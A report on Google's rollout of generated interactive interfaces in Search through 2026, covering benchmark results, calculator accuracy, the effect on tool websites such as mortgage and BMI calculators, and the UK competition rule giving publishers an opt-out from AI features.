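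Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score was 80.5, while its predecessor's pass rate was 27.5%. Most of the difference probably comes from the scoring, because an average gives credit for partial success. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a page about gravity got 0.9 for intention and 0.9 for structure, but only 0.3 for behaviour because its falling apple broke the laws of physics and vanished after repeated clicks. The page averages 0.7 but fails. The pass rate suits calculators better, since an attractive form with the right boxes is useless if the result is wrong.

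*I-WebGenBench* (2026), which covers 201 interactive science applications, traces most interaction failures in generated pages to missing code for responding to the user, rather than to problems displaying the page.

Mistakes in the logic are harder to spot. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026), the study of tools most like calculators, found many in tools for questions such as how a change in spending would affect revenue. Some of these tools ran and looked plausible but were based on a misreading of the question, so the user could see an "optimal" answer to a different problem. One kind of error reversed a limit, so a maximum became a minimum. Another put a limit on revenue when the user had asked for one on spending.

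Only one of these studies compares interfaces with text by whether the task gets done. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), from the University of Hong Kong and Microsoft Research, uses 300 tasks, such as changing a flight booking. The model looks up the relevant records and generates a form, a simulated user fills it in, and the model carries out the request. A task counts as done only if the database ends up exactly as it should.

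With generated forms, Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, succeeded at least once in three attempts on 46.7% of the tasks, compared with 44.7% with a text-based system called smolagents. Across nine models, generated forms raised the success rate by an average of 4.5 percentage points (95% interval 2.4 to 6.6). That benefit is real but tiny compared with the lead that interfaces have over text when people say which they prefer. The two systems also organised the work differently, so the forms may not account for the whole difference.

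In the test, 52% of the failures happened because the simulated user couldn't operate the form properly. For example, a form might allow only one choice when the user needed several. Such mistakes may not last long, because a small model trained on this kind of task improved from 9.3% to 58%, surpassing Claude Opus 5.

The researchers also asked reviewers to compare text with generated forms on 100 tasks. The user and the model needed an average of 3.4 rounds of dialogue with text and 1.2 with a form. The researchers chose only tasks on which the form had worked in all three attempts, so the reduction applies to forms that work.

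## December 2025 to August 2026: from paying subscribers to AI Overviews

In November 2025, generative UI in Search was available only to paying subscribers in the United States who looked for it. Google removed these conditions over the next nine months.

| Date | Who could get a generated interface in Search | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States | Open AI Mode and select "Thinking" |
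| December 2025 | Everyone in the United States | Open AI Mode and select "Thinking with 3 Pro" |
| By 19 August 2026 | Anyone using AI Mode in English, worldwide | Ask in AI Mode |
| From 19 August 2026 | Some users of ordinary search | Enter a query that triggers one |

### Free access in the United States

In December 2025, Google made Gemini 3 Flash, a faster model, the default in AI Mode worldwide. In the same announcement, it opened Gemini 3 Pro to everyone in the United States, with higher usage limits for subscribers. Google mentioned interactive tools and simulations only when describing the Pro model, which users had to select from a menu, so people who kept the default presumably continued to get answers without them.

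Later reports tend to leave this step out. In June 2026, *AI Mode in Google Search will soon let everyone build interactive diagrams* (McNeal, 2026) still described interactive visuals in AI Mode as a subscriber feature, and Search Engine Journal called the August release an expansion from paid subscribers. Google's post is better evidence of who had access. Unless Google withdrew the free version in the meantime, Americans had free access to generative UI for eight months before it reached AI Overviews. For them, the main change in August was that they no longer had to look for it.

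### A path from AI Overviews into AI Mode

When Gemini 3 came out, Google used it in AI Overviews only for the most difficult questions. According to Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews*, these were picked out by a router, a program that assigns each query to a model. On 27 January 2026, Google made Gemini 3 the default for overviews worldwide. Overviews then ran on the same generation of models that Google was using to build interfaces in AI Mode, though they did not yet contain generated interfaces themselves.

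The other half of the January update, which probably mattered more for what came later, let users move from an overview into AI Mode by typing a follow-up question. PPC Land reported that Google had been testing this on phones since December, with an "Ask Anything" button at the bottom of expanded overviews. Even people who only wanted to read the rest of an overview could end up in AI Mode, because tapping "Show more" opened its chat interface, according to 9to5Google's *Google AI Overviews get Gemini 3 upgrade, seamless AI Mode transfer* (2026).

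Google's *Just ask anything* justifies the change by citing the company's own testing, in which people preferred a search that "flows naturally into a conversation". The change also linked ordinary search directly to the part of Google that could build tools.

In March 2026, Google also gave people in the United States a way to build tools deliberately with Canvas, a workspace inside AI Mode for plans and projects that take more than one sitting. Canvas had been an opt-in experiment until 4 March, when Google opened it to all US users in English and added support for writing and coding, according to Android Authority's *Now's your chance to try Google's Canvas in AI Mode* (2026). A user describes a tool, gets a working prototype and then refines it with further requests or by editing the code. Google's *Use Canvas in AI Mode to get things done* gives the example of an early tester's dashboard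 for tracking scholarship requirements, deadlines and amounts.

Someone who opens Canvas has already decided to make a tool, whereas with generative UI the model determines whether a question would benefit from one. Canvas therefore probably competes more with spreadsheets than with a page people find by searching for "loan calculator".

### Gemini 3.5 Flash and the problem of speed

On 19 May 2026, at I/O, its annual developer conference, Google made its new Gemini 3.5 Flash the default model in AI Mode. Google reported that the model beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model released three months earlier, on several difficult tests of coding and multi-step work. It scored 76.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. Google also said it could often do long tasks for less than half the cost of other leading models. The cost mattered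 because Google was about to offer everybody free pages with working code, which are much longer than a summary of a few paragraphs.

The figures for speed come from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as quoted by the search consultant Marie Haynes and reported by PPC Land (2026). Pichai said that Gemini 3.5 Flash was about four times faster than most leading models, and 12 times faster inside Antigravity, Google's coding system. (The wording leaves it unclear what the 12 refers to, but the comparison is probably with the same leading models.)

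These figures allow a rough estimate for Search. The research version took a minute or two. If it ran at the speed of a typical leading model, and if nearly all of that time was the model writing, a fourfold speedup would cut the wait to between 15 and 30 seconds, and a twelvefold speedup to between 5 and 10. The real waits could well be longer, because both assumptions are generous and a faster model doesn't speed up web searches or image loading.

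Even 15 seconds is a long wait on the ordinary results page, where the links appear almost immediately. PPC Land argues that faster models make it practical to generate interfaces at scale, and this seems right, at least for queries Google hasn't seen before.

Google could avoid the wait for common queries by generating an interface once, storing it and showing it to everyone who types the same words, such as "ph scale". Whether it does this is unknown. A stored interface would be similar to a templated tool built by a model, and Google's staff could check it before anyone used it. The worries about unchecked formulas would then apply mainly to rarer queries, where each user gets a page that nobody has seen before.

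### What Antigravity adds

Antigravity is Google's platform for developing software with AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. Its core is a harness, the software that gives a model tools, divides a job among several agents and tracks work in progress. Google tuned Gemini 3.5 Flash and this harness to work together. Google also offers developers a version in which the agent has its own remote computer, where it can run code, manage files and browse the web.

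At I/O, Google said it was bringing Antigravity into Search so that Search could build a response in whatever format suited the question. Its examples were learning about astrophysics and seeing how a watch works.

An agent that can run code could catch mistakes that the prototype's post-processors were likely to miss. With its own computer, it could open the finished page, press the buttons and rewrite whatever didn't respond, such as the map in Android Authority's Gran Canaria itinerary. It could also check a loan payment shown on the page by calculating it separately.

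But every round of testing adds to the wait, and Google hasn't explained how much of Antigravity runs when someone types a query. Search may use the full cycle of writing, testing and correcting only for larger projects. No one has published a test of the pages Search has produced since the change, so it's unclear whether they are more reliable than the ones Google's researchers tested in 2025.

Google promised at I/O that generative UI would be available to everyone in Search "this summer, free of charge". Google didn't say whether "Search" included AI Overviews. Three weeks later, McNeal still described the feature as upcoming, and only in AI Mode.

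Google also redesigned the search box at I/O. The new box expands as people type, accepts images, files and browser tabs, and suggests ways to complete a question. This could affect tool pages because generated interfaces have their clearest advantage on long, specific requests. AI Mode queries are already about three times as long as conventional ones, according to PPC Land. If the new box leads people to write queries that long in ordinary search, more of their queries will be too specific for any existing page to quite fit.

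### Mini apps

A generated interface is made for one question, but at I/O Google also announced dashboards and trackers that people could keep returning to, which it called "mini apps". Its examples were planning a wedding, managing a house move and following a fitness routine. For the fitness routine, Search would code a tracker that draws on reviews, live maps and local weather.

The research prototype's pages couldn't save anything, but a tracker has to store its records, either in the browser or in the user's Google account. In her analysis of the keynote, Haynes also suggested that a meal-planning app could connect to the delivery service Instacart and order missing ingredients.

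If mini apps work as Google described them, they would compete with budgeting services and other sites that one-off interfaces can't easily replace.

So far, though, there is little to assess. Google said in May that mini apps would arrive "in the coming months", first for Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States. PPC Land still listed them as planned after another feature from I/O, agents that monitor the web for a user, launched in June. As of early December 2026, Google does not appear to have announced their launch. People in the United States can already make something similar in Canvas for free, but they have to set out to do so.

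### The announcement of 19 August

Verma, a product manager for Search, presented generative UI as one of five tools for the new school year. Verma said the feature had "launched globally in English in AI Mode" but had only "started rolling out" in AI Overviews.

Verma's main example is a student learning about pH, a measure of acidity. The student searches for "ph scale" and gets an interactive visual in AI Overview. Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews* reproduces Google's picture of it, which shows where vinegar falls on the scale. When the student asks to see citrus fruits on the same scale, the follow-up moves them into AI Mode, which builds a new interface for that question. A student who already knows what tool they want can go straight to AI Mode and describe it.

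These steps require different work from the system. The pH scale is the same for everyone, and many chemistry sites already have a diagram of it. For the citrus chart, the model needs a pH value for each fruit (lemon juice is close to 2, orange juice usually between 3 and 4) and has to design a page that perhaps nobody has made before.

If the example is typical, AI Overviews will show fairly general tools and AI Mode will show customised ones. That would be worse for websites than the reverse, because most tool pages offer general tools and people see overviews without asking for AI. But this is one example, and Google chose it. Google demonstrated its loan calculator in AI Mode. Verma's post shows no financial or health calculator in an overview, although nothing in the description of the technology would prevent one.

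Practice quizzes arrived at the same time and were more widely available. They were already free worldwide in English, in both AI Overviews and AI Mode. A student can ask for a quiz on any subject, or for help with one of nine standardised tests. These include India's JEE and NEET, Brazil's ENEM, and the SAT, ACT and GRE, which American universities use for admissions. Verma suggests asking for a quiz on the most common SAT vocabulary. Search returns questions that the student can answer on the page, with an explanation for each response and links for further reading.

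For the test-preparation quizzes, Google draws on material from four education companies, The Princeton Review, Careers360, PhysicsWallah and Akira Enem. They are named partners, which is unusual for an AI feature in Search, since a website can become a source for an overview without any agreement with Google. Verma's post doesn't include the terms, so it isn't clear whether Google pays the companies or they benefit mainly from being mentioned. It's also unclear whether the model writes the interface for each quiz or puts new questions into a fixed format. A fixed format would work well and be faster, because a quiz needs little more than a question, some options and a button.

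The other study features were homework help from photos in Google Lens, notebooks for organising course material in AI Mode, and study documents that Search creates from a student's own files.

### What Google did not announce

Google didn't specify what triggers a generated interface in AI Overviews, how often one appears, which languages the rollout covers, or when it would finish.

Reid said that in AI Mode, the model adds a tool when it detects that one would help. If AI Overviews work the same way, Google first decides whether to show an overview for a query, and then whether to include something interactive in it. Outsiders can observe these decisions only by running searches and looking at the results. The tools in AI Overviews are probably limited to English, since that is the only language Google has announced for AI Mode.

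Reports differ on when the rollout will finish. On 19 August, Matt Southern wrote in Search Engine Journal that Google expected generative UI to be fully available in AI Overviews within the coming weeks. Two days later, he wrote that the announcement gave no date for completion. Verma's post supports the later report, since it uses "in the coming weeks" for the homework feature in Lens and gives no timetable for generative UI in AI Overviews. Google may have given Southern the estimate separately, or he may have mistakenly applied the Lens timetable to generative UI.

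As of early December 2026, Google does not appear to have announced that the rollout was complete, and nobody seems to have published a count of how many overviews contain a generated interface. In *Generative UI Could Turn Google Into Your Booking.com*, Manic (2026) wrote in late October that Google and OpenAI "now build answers as interfaces", which implies that the feature is established but doesn't help estimate how common it is. Most public evidence of what these overviews look like still comes from Google's own demonstrations.

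Site owners can search for their own keywords, and if an interactive tool appears, they know the query can trigger one. They learn much less if nothing appears, because the query may be of the wrong type or the rollout may not have reached their account, country or language.

### More of the page for AI Overviews

Nine days after the announcement, Google confirmed another change to AI Overviews that affects the same websites. Until then, an overview usually showed a short extract with a "Show more" button. For some queries, Google now expands the whole overview automatically and opens the box for follow-up questions beneath it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Pushing Searchers Into AI Mode, Drops Show More Button* (2026) credits the discovery to Chris Long, who posted an example on X, and notes that the ordinary links are now far down the page.

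Google told Search Engine Roundtable that overviews expand when its systems determine that this is "most useful for people". They don't expand if the person has already started scrolling past, because the person would lose their place. So people who pause at the top of the page are the most likely to see a full overview, and they would also have been the most likely to click one of the first few links.

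On 28 August, Search Engine Roundtable described the expansion as a test. By 31 August it was widely in use, though still only for some searches, according to *Google is making AI Overviews even bigger on some search queries* (Schoon, 2026).

Google justifies the expanded version by saying that people find Search more helpful with it and "engage deeper in follow-up exploration". The second reason is weak from a website's point of view, because follow-up questions take place in AI Mode. This measure would improve if people stayed with Google's AI instead of visiting a site, even if the site would have served them better.

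Google hasn't linked the expansion to generative UI, and an overview can expand without containing anything interactive. But the larger format suits interactive visuals, because sliders and input boxes need more room than a few lines of text and would be awkward to use if half of the visual were hidden behind a button. The expansion also hurts tool pages when no generated interface appears, because it pushes their links lower on the page.

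It also makes ordinary search look more like AI Mode. Schwartz (2026), in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries*, describes the result as an AI Mode type of experience within the main search page. In May, Haynes observed that Google had not made AI Mode the default but was getting close. By November, Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, described AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional search as becoming a single product. AI Mode is still separate and optional, but someone who types a few words into the ordinary search box may now see a full-length AI answer, a prompt to continue the conversation and sometimes a working tool above the first link.

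## After August 2026: which websites' tools a generated interface can replace

Two days after Google's announcement, Matt Southern argued in Search Engine Journal that generative UI threatens different websites from those AI Overviews had already affected with written summaries, which compete with pages people read. A generated interface competes with interactive tools, such as a finance site's payment calculator or a health site's BMI tool, and it appears inside the search result that would otherwise have sent those sites a visitor.

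Less than three weeks later, someone found an example that Google hadn't chosen for a demonstration. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Character Counter Tool*, reported on 7 September that searches for variations of "character counter" brought up an AI Overview with a working tool for measuring the length of a text. The person who spotted it predicted that wordcounter.net and similar sites, which exist to do this, would "suffer heavily". Schwartz agreed, and compared the counter to the weather forecasts and dictionary definitions that Google had earlier added to its results.

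A model may not have written this counter. The same widget seems to appear for several wordings of the query, as we would expect if Google's staff had built a single templated tool. Wordcounter.net could lose visitors either way.

### Public formulas and private data

Southern sorts tools by what they need to work. Tools that apply public formulas to generic inputs, such as mortgage calculators and unit converters, are the easiest to reproduce. Tools that need non-public data, a user account or a connection to another service are harder, because the prototype's model builds a page using only the query, its training and what it can find by searching.

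The search consultant Nikki Pilkington (2026) makes the same distinction in *Which Tool Pages Are Most At Risk From AI Overviews?* She notes that Google builds a new calculator rather than copying an existing one, so hiding a calculator's code protects very little if the formula is in textbooks. She advises owners to ask whether their tool does anything that Google can't work out on its own.

Her examples of safer material are regional pricing benchmarks, cost assumptions from ten years of a firm's own projects, and a sector's compliance thresholds. The thresholds are a doubtful choice, because regulators usually publish them and a search can find them. The benchmarks are safe only while they stay private. If a firm publishes them in a table on an ordinary web page, Google's model could use the numbers in its own interface.

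### A mortgage calculator in full

One of Google's first examples of generative UI in Search was a calculator that compares two mortgages. Suppose someone borrowing $300,000 at 6% a year is choosing between a 30-year and a 15-year term. The monthly payment is again *Pr* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*).

Here the loan *P* is $300,000 and the monthly rate *r* is 0.06 / 12, or 0.005, so *Pr* is $1,500. Over 30 years there are 360 payments (*n*), and 1.005^−360 is about 0.1660. The monthly payment is $1,500 / 0.8340, or $1,798.65. Over 15 years there are 180 payments, 1.005^−180 is about 0.4075, and the payment is $1,500 / 0.5925, or $2,531.57.

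| | 30 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1,798.65 | $2,531.57 |
| Total of all payments | about $647,500 | about $455,700 |
| Interest | about $347,500 | about $155,700 |

The shorter loan costs $733 more a month but saves about $191,800 in interest. The user enters the loan amount, the rate and the two terms, and the formula calculates the rest. The page doesn't need to save anything or contact another service, so even the prototype's strict rules would allow it.

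The same formula can be rearranged to handle requests that a basic calculator may have no box for. If the borrower takes the 30-year loan but pays an extra $200 every month, the loan is paid off in a little over 23 years and the interest falls by about $91,000. A generated interface could include a slider for extra payments because the user mentioned them in the query.

Only a lender, or a comparison site connected to lenders, can quote a borrower's actual interest rate. The table assumes 6%, but 15-year loans usually have lower rates than 30-year ones. At 5.5%, the shorter loan would cost $2,451.25 a month and about $141,200 in interest, $14,500 less than in the table. Google's model can search for today's average rates, but a particular borrower's rate depends on their credit record, their deposit and the property.

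A lender can also save an application, check the borrower's income and hold a rate for a few weeks. These services bring in the revenue, and a company like NerdWallet offers its calculator mainly to attract borrowers. A generated calculator can't arrange a loan, but it can still reduce the number of people who go on to ask for one.

### Converters, quizzes, checkers and hotels

A unit converter is the clearest case of a formula tool. One pound is exactly 0.45359237 kilograms, and that won't change. Google has converted units since 2003, so generative UI adds little except for more specific requests, such as converting a whole recipe from cups to grams. The recipe also requires each ingredient's weight per cup, because a cup of sugar weighs more than a cup of flour, but that data is easy to find.

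The formula for body mass index (BMI), weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, is just as simple. Someone who weighs 80 kg and is 1.80 m tall has a BMI of 24.7. Interpreting the number takes more care, because the thresholds vary. The usual threshold for being overweight is 25, but British guidance lowers it to 23 for people of South Asian or Chinese background, among others, and children need charts for their age and sex. All of this is public too, so a generated interface could include it, but a hastily built one could leave it out and tell some users that their weight is healthy when their doctor would disagree.

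Some practice quizzes are easier to replace than others. A model can write vocabulary questions without private data, and Southern expects education sites to face the most immediate competition because Google launched its study tools first. But for standardised tests, Google uses material from four education companies, which suggests it didn't want to rely on the model alone. A test-preparation site may also have accounts that track a student's progress and years of other students' results, which it can use to estimate how a score compares.

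Some website checkers are easier to rebuild than others. A readability grader is easy because it applies a published formula to text that the user pastes in. A broken-link checker has to visit the site, and browsers generally stop one web page from reading the contents of another. A backlink checker, which lists the sites that link to a page, needs an index of much of the web. A self-contained page couldn't do either of these last two jobs, but Google could, since it has such an index and already runs a free test of how fast websites load.

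Google already offers much of what a hotel price comparison tool does, although by Southern's division such a tool should be among the safest. It mostly sorts prices, so it barely needs a formula, and its value comes from live rates and availability. In *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search*, Byers (2026) announced on 27 August that users in the United States could compare hotels in AI Mode, read guest reviews and book a room through Google Pay. The partners include Booking.com, Expedia, Hilton and Marriott. The hotel or booking site is still the seller and handles customer service.

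AI Mode also tracks flight prices from more than 300 airlines and travel sites, and emails the user when the prices change. Byers doesn't present any of this as generative UI, but it shows that Google can get private data by agreement, and that companies will supply it if they still get the sale. Whether anyone who has the data would want to share it with Google probably matters more to a site owner than whether the data is private.

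Southern expects the boundary to move as well, because Google's planned mini apps would be permanent tools that people return to. Even so, the distinction between formulas and data helps sites decide which pages to worry about first, since they can't do much to stop Google from applying a formula, such as the one for a mortgage payment.

### The comparison with Booking.com

Slobodan Manic, a consultant who helps companies adapt their websites to AI, thinks that sites with valuable data have a problem too. After Google's I/O conference in May, he argued in *Generative UI in Search Ends the Page-as-Destination Era* that a site's data would become a component of Google's own interface. Users would see the site's prices or specifications in Google's layout, next to a button Google chose, without ever reaching the site. Owners would have to ask whether Google had used their data and whether the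 button led back to them.

In October, Manic compared the decision facing businesses with hotels' decision about whether to list on Booking.com. Listing there helps hotels reach more travellers, but Booking.com takes a commission and controls how they appear. *How Booking.com Became Hotels' Biggest Enemy*, from Harvard's D3, reports that online travel agencies had 39% of the US online booking market by 2018, and that the two largest had increased their revenue by 19% a year since 2016, far faster than the hotel industry.

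The trade publication Hospitality Today, in *Google was never going to save you*, expects a similar dependence on Google. It reports that Marriott's chief executive told analysts in February 2026 that Marriott was working with Google on a "priority search experience" in AI Mode, and argues that most hotels couldn't afford such an arrangement. Some evidence suggests otherwise. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode With Direct Hotel Booking Links Inside Responses* (2026) describes a screenshot from May in which AI Mode linked to hotels' official websites alongside the booking agencies. Such links would help hotels avoid commissions, but Search Engine Roundtable couldn't reproduce the result and thought it might be a test.

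The comparison works well for a business that sells something Google can't generate. A hotel still hosts the guest and gets paid when the booking comes through someone else's website. But a site that offers a free BMI calculator and earns its money from advertising would be worse off than the hotels were, because if Google shows the result, there is no customer to send to the site and no sale on which to pay a commission.

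### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

Google has for years offered its own versions of the tools people worry about most. Its hand-built mortgage calculator dates from 2015, so mortgage sites that still get visits from Google do so despite a free alternative on the results page. For a plain search such as "mortgage calculator", a generated version may mainly replace Google's own older tool, and these sites could lose few additional visits. This argument is much weaker for rarer calculations for which Google never built a tool.

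Established tools should also be harder to beat than the freelancers' pages in Google's test, because they have explanations, worked examples and sensible defaults. But this only helps if people see them, and someone who gets an adequate answer at the top of the results has no reason to check whether a link further down is better.

People who already know a good tool may not search for one. Skift (2023) reported that more than half of Booking's traffic came directly to its own sites and apps, without paid advertising on Google. AI doesn't appear to have changed the company's position much. *Booking Holdings CFO says even AI hyperscalers don't know their ROI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that language models account for less than 1% of the room nights it sells. Customers may also be reluctant to finish a purchase through an AI. *Hotels are moving into ChatGPT, but not the payment* (Constantin,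 2026) cites Accenture research in which only 9% of people wanted AI to buy things for them. Radisson and Motel 6 launched apps inside ChatGPT in July 2026, but guests can't pay there.

Booking.com is a household name, and people spend hundreds of dollars there, so these figures are weak evidence about a site that someone uses once to work out the area of a circle. Habit probably protects tools for repeated work. A bookkeeper who adds sales tax to invoices every week wants the same boxes in the same places. Google Cloud's guide to generative UI similarly recommends traditional interfaces for core workflows and settings, and generated ones for exploring data and answering complex questions.

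A person who needs one number gets it sooner from the results page, without a cookie notice or a page full of advertisements, and can ask for a version that fits their own case. If the number is right, they are better off, even though the website loses advertising revenue. Users may be worse off later if they need a tool whose rules change, such as an income tax calculator. The model needs a source for the new tax rates, and the people who publish clear explanations of them often do so to attract visitors, so they may stop if fewer people visit. This isn't a concern for most formulas, which will still be in textbooks.

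### Mistakes in a calculator that works

All of this assumes that the number is right. A calculator with a wrong formula can look as finished as a correct one, and some mistakes only show up for certain inputs. At an interest rate of 0%, for example, the mortgage formula divides zero by zero, so a careful programmer adds a rule for this case that divides the loan by the number of payments.

Leviathan and colleagues report that the prompt for Google's prototype includes an instruction to wrap risky calculations in code that catches and logs errors. The log is in a part of the browser that ordinary users never open. A wrong formula usually causes no error, so it wouldn't be logged.

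A calculator can also apply the correct formula to the wrong question. The 15-year mortgage saves $191,800 in interest only if the borrower keeps it to the end. Someone who sells the house after five years will have paid about $87,100 in interest on the 30-year loan and $79,900 on the 15-year one, a difference of $7,200. A calculator meant to find "the most long-term savings" should include a field for how long the borrower expects to stay.

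*Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* reports how often three models made mistakes of this kind when building tools for business questions. Depending on the model, 17 to 45% of attempts produced no working interface. Of the interfaces that did appear, up to 77.5% misrepresented or left out the goal of the analysis where the question had one, and up to 58.2% misrepresented or left out its limits. The researchers could find these mistakes only by reading the code line by line.

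These figures are for the worst model on each measure, and the questions are much harder than calculating a loan payment. Many require the model to work backwards from a target or predict customers' behaviour from a dataset. The figures are therefore a better guide to what might go wrong in a custom business dashboard than in a BMI calculator.

*Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (Uddin, 2026) tested calculations that depend on official rules. Three models wrote 450 short programs for safety tasks on building sites, such as calculating how much clear space a worker needs below them to fall safely. About 85% of the programs ran, and about 45% of those gave wrong results without any sign of failure. Informal requests made the models more likely to invent missing numbers.

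The 45% figure is probably far too high for Google's current system. Uddin used small, older models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). He also told them to fill in realistic values for anything missing instead of asking the user, whereas a web calculator would normally have a box for the missing number. Another AI model did much of the grading. The finding more likely to last is that when a program runs, that is poor evidence that its result is right.

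Automatic repair doesn't solve this, because most of it responds to error messages. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey of research on using models to solve planning and allocation problems, reports that only 21 to 31% of failures are pure coding errors that such messages can help fix. The rest include programs that run without errors but solve a different problem from the one the user described.

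One method in the survey changes an input and checks whether the result responds. For one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models, this raised the share of correct solutions from 22.6% to 31.1%. It would work much better on a mortgage calculator, where it is obvious how the result should change. Doubling the loan should double the payment, and a longer term should lower the payment but increase the total interest. Google could run checks like these before showing a page, but it hasn't said whether it does.

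Another option is to have a second model inspect the formulas. In *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025), researchers planted four errors in a spreadsheet that classifies triangles, and most of the chatbots they tried missed all four. Models have become much better since then, so that result is mainly of historical interest, but nobody seems to have run a similar test on generated interfaces in Search.

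Calculators written and maintained by people also contain mistakes. MedCalc-Bench is a set of medical calculation problems for testing AI models, with its own calculators to supply the correct answers. An audit of it, *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), found more than 20 errors in those calculators. One calculator converted fentanyl patch doses to morphine using a factor of 0.13, where US guidelines give 2.4. It would have counted a patch that releases 25 micrograms an hour as about 3 milligrams of morphine a day instead of 60.

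The auditors could correct that factor because the code was public and didn't change from day to day, and everyone who uses the corrected version benefits. A page made for one query has no named maintainer, and even if a user notices a mistake, the next person who asks may get different code with the same mistake, a new one or none. One-off pages are safer in one respect, since a mistake in one misleads a single person rather than the thousands who use a popular calculator before somebody notices. But mistakes that models make repeatedly could reach just as many people and would be harder to trace.

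Google could store some generated tools and have them maintained. Google Cloud's guide describes reusing a generated interface for similar queries. For a rare tax or medical calculation, a professional body or government agency that publishes its own tool still has a clear advantage, because users can check the tool's author and the date of its last update.

### What commentators advise

Southern suggests that site owners list their tools and mark which ones a generated page could rebuild from public information and which need data only the owner holds. When generated interfaces start to appear for the site's main queries, owners can use the list to decide where to look first. He also advises marketing agencies to think carefully before proposing a calculator meant mainly to attract traffic and links. A tool that uses the client's own data would be a stronger proposal.

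The list takes almost no effort and is worth making. Building a tool on private data is harder, because many small sites have no such data and collecting it can cost far more than programming a formula. A simple calculator may also be worth keeping for reasons unrelated to search. For example, people already on a mortgage broker's site still want to work out their payments.

Manic recommends publishing original data in a form that machines can read, then running important queries in AI Mode to see whether Google uses it. He says the only way to get a site's data into a generated layout is schema markup, which labels things like prices and opening hours for search engines. That seems too strong, because the published prototype gets its facts from ordinary Google searches and its instructions don't require labelled data.

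Whether to follow Pilkington or Manic depends on how the business makes money. A hotel or a shop gains if Google displays its prices correctly and the customer then buys, wherever the purchase happens. A publisher that earns its money from advertising or subscriptions needs people to visit, so it has more reason to keep its best data inside the tool and put only a sample on the open page. It would still have to publish enough for people to find the tool.

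## What site owners can refuse, and what competition law says

Keeping data off the open page is a blunt way to stop Google from using it. Since 31 August 2026, every website has also had a setting that removes its pages from Google's AI features but leaves them in ordinary search results. How much this setting helps a site with a calculator depends on whether Google needs the site's page to build a rival calculator.

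### The older settings

Until 2026, a site could not leave AI Overviews without giving up something in ordinary Search. Matt Southern goes through the choices in Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now*.

| Setting | Effect on AI Overviews | Effect on ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| noindex | Removes the page | Removes the page |
| nosnippet | Keeps the page's text out | Removes the extract under the page's link |
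| Google-Extended | None: it limits the training of Gemini models and the use of the page in the Gemini app | None |
| Search generative AI control (new in 2026) | Removes the site's text and links | None, according to Google |

A site can also use a robots.txt file to tell Google's crawler not to visit its pages, but this doesn't reliably remove them from Search.

The older settings can also be slow. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Troubleshooting On Blocking Content From AI Mode & AI Overviews* (2025) quotes Google as saying that it must recrawl a page before a change takes effect, which can take from several days to several months. The new control usually takes effect within days.

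### How the opt-out works, and where

Google announced the control on 3 June 2026 in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. Sites are included unless they opt out. If a site does, Google stops linking to it in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features of Discover, its feed of suggested reading. Google also stops using the site for grounding, which means giving the model text from web pages to base its answer on. Google says it doesn't use the choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search.

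At first, only some site owners in the UK had the control. Google said it would start acting on their choices on 17 June. Some American accounts had the control by July, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) quotes Google's note that the control had reached all websites worldwide by 31 August. That date was twelve days after generative UI started to appear in AI Overviews.

Owners make the choice for each "property" in Search Console, which can be a whole domain or everything under one address, such as example.com/business/. According to Google's *Search generative AI control*, a property inside a larger one inherits its setting unless the owner changes it. A site that keeps its calculators in one directory can therefore exclude them and leave its articles in, or do the reverse. The help page mentions no setting by country, so a site apparently can't leave AI Overviews in Britain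 and stay in them in the United States.

### The UK requirement

The control is available worldwide, but the UK rule behind it covers only what people in the UK see. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then set rules for its conduct. The CMA gave Google this status in general search on 10 October 2025. It proposed a rule on publishers' content in January 2026 and imposed it on 3 June, the day Google announced its control.

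The Act permits only certain types of rule. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* relies mainly on the power to stop Google from requiring or encouraging publishers to use its generative AI alongside its traditional search engine. The older settings had much the same effect as such a requirement, since a site that wanted an ordinary listing with an extract also had to let Google use its text in overviews.

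The CMA defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so one person running a unit converter has the same rights as a newspaper. Publishers outside the UK, such as a calculator site in Poland, can also rely on the rule, but only for what Google shows to users in the UK. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains that this broad coverage puts publishers on an even footing, because a site that withdraws is less likely to lose visitors to rivals that have no way to withdraw.

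Most of the rule took effect on 3 December 2026, but Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from grounding. Google must also explain how it uses publishers' content, credit it clearly and provide figures on how users engage with it. The rule lasts until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

Google objected to controls for individual pages, arguing that it would have to crawl sites constantly and that users would get an inconsistent service. The CMA saw no evidence of the extra crawling, and Google later said it could introduce these controls if given nine months. Google also complained that parts of the rule could restrict it more than its AI competitors.

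Several publishers asked for separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the CMA didn't require them. It thought they might make the choice too complicated and saw no evidence that they were needed. A tool site that wants links in AI Mode but objects to AI Overviews on the ordinary results page therefore has to accept both or neither.

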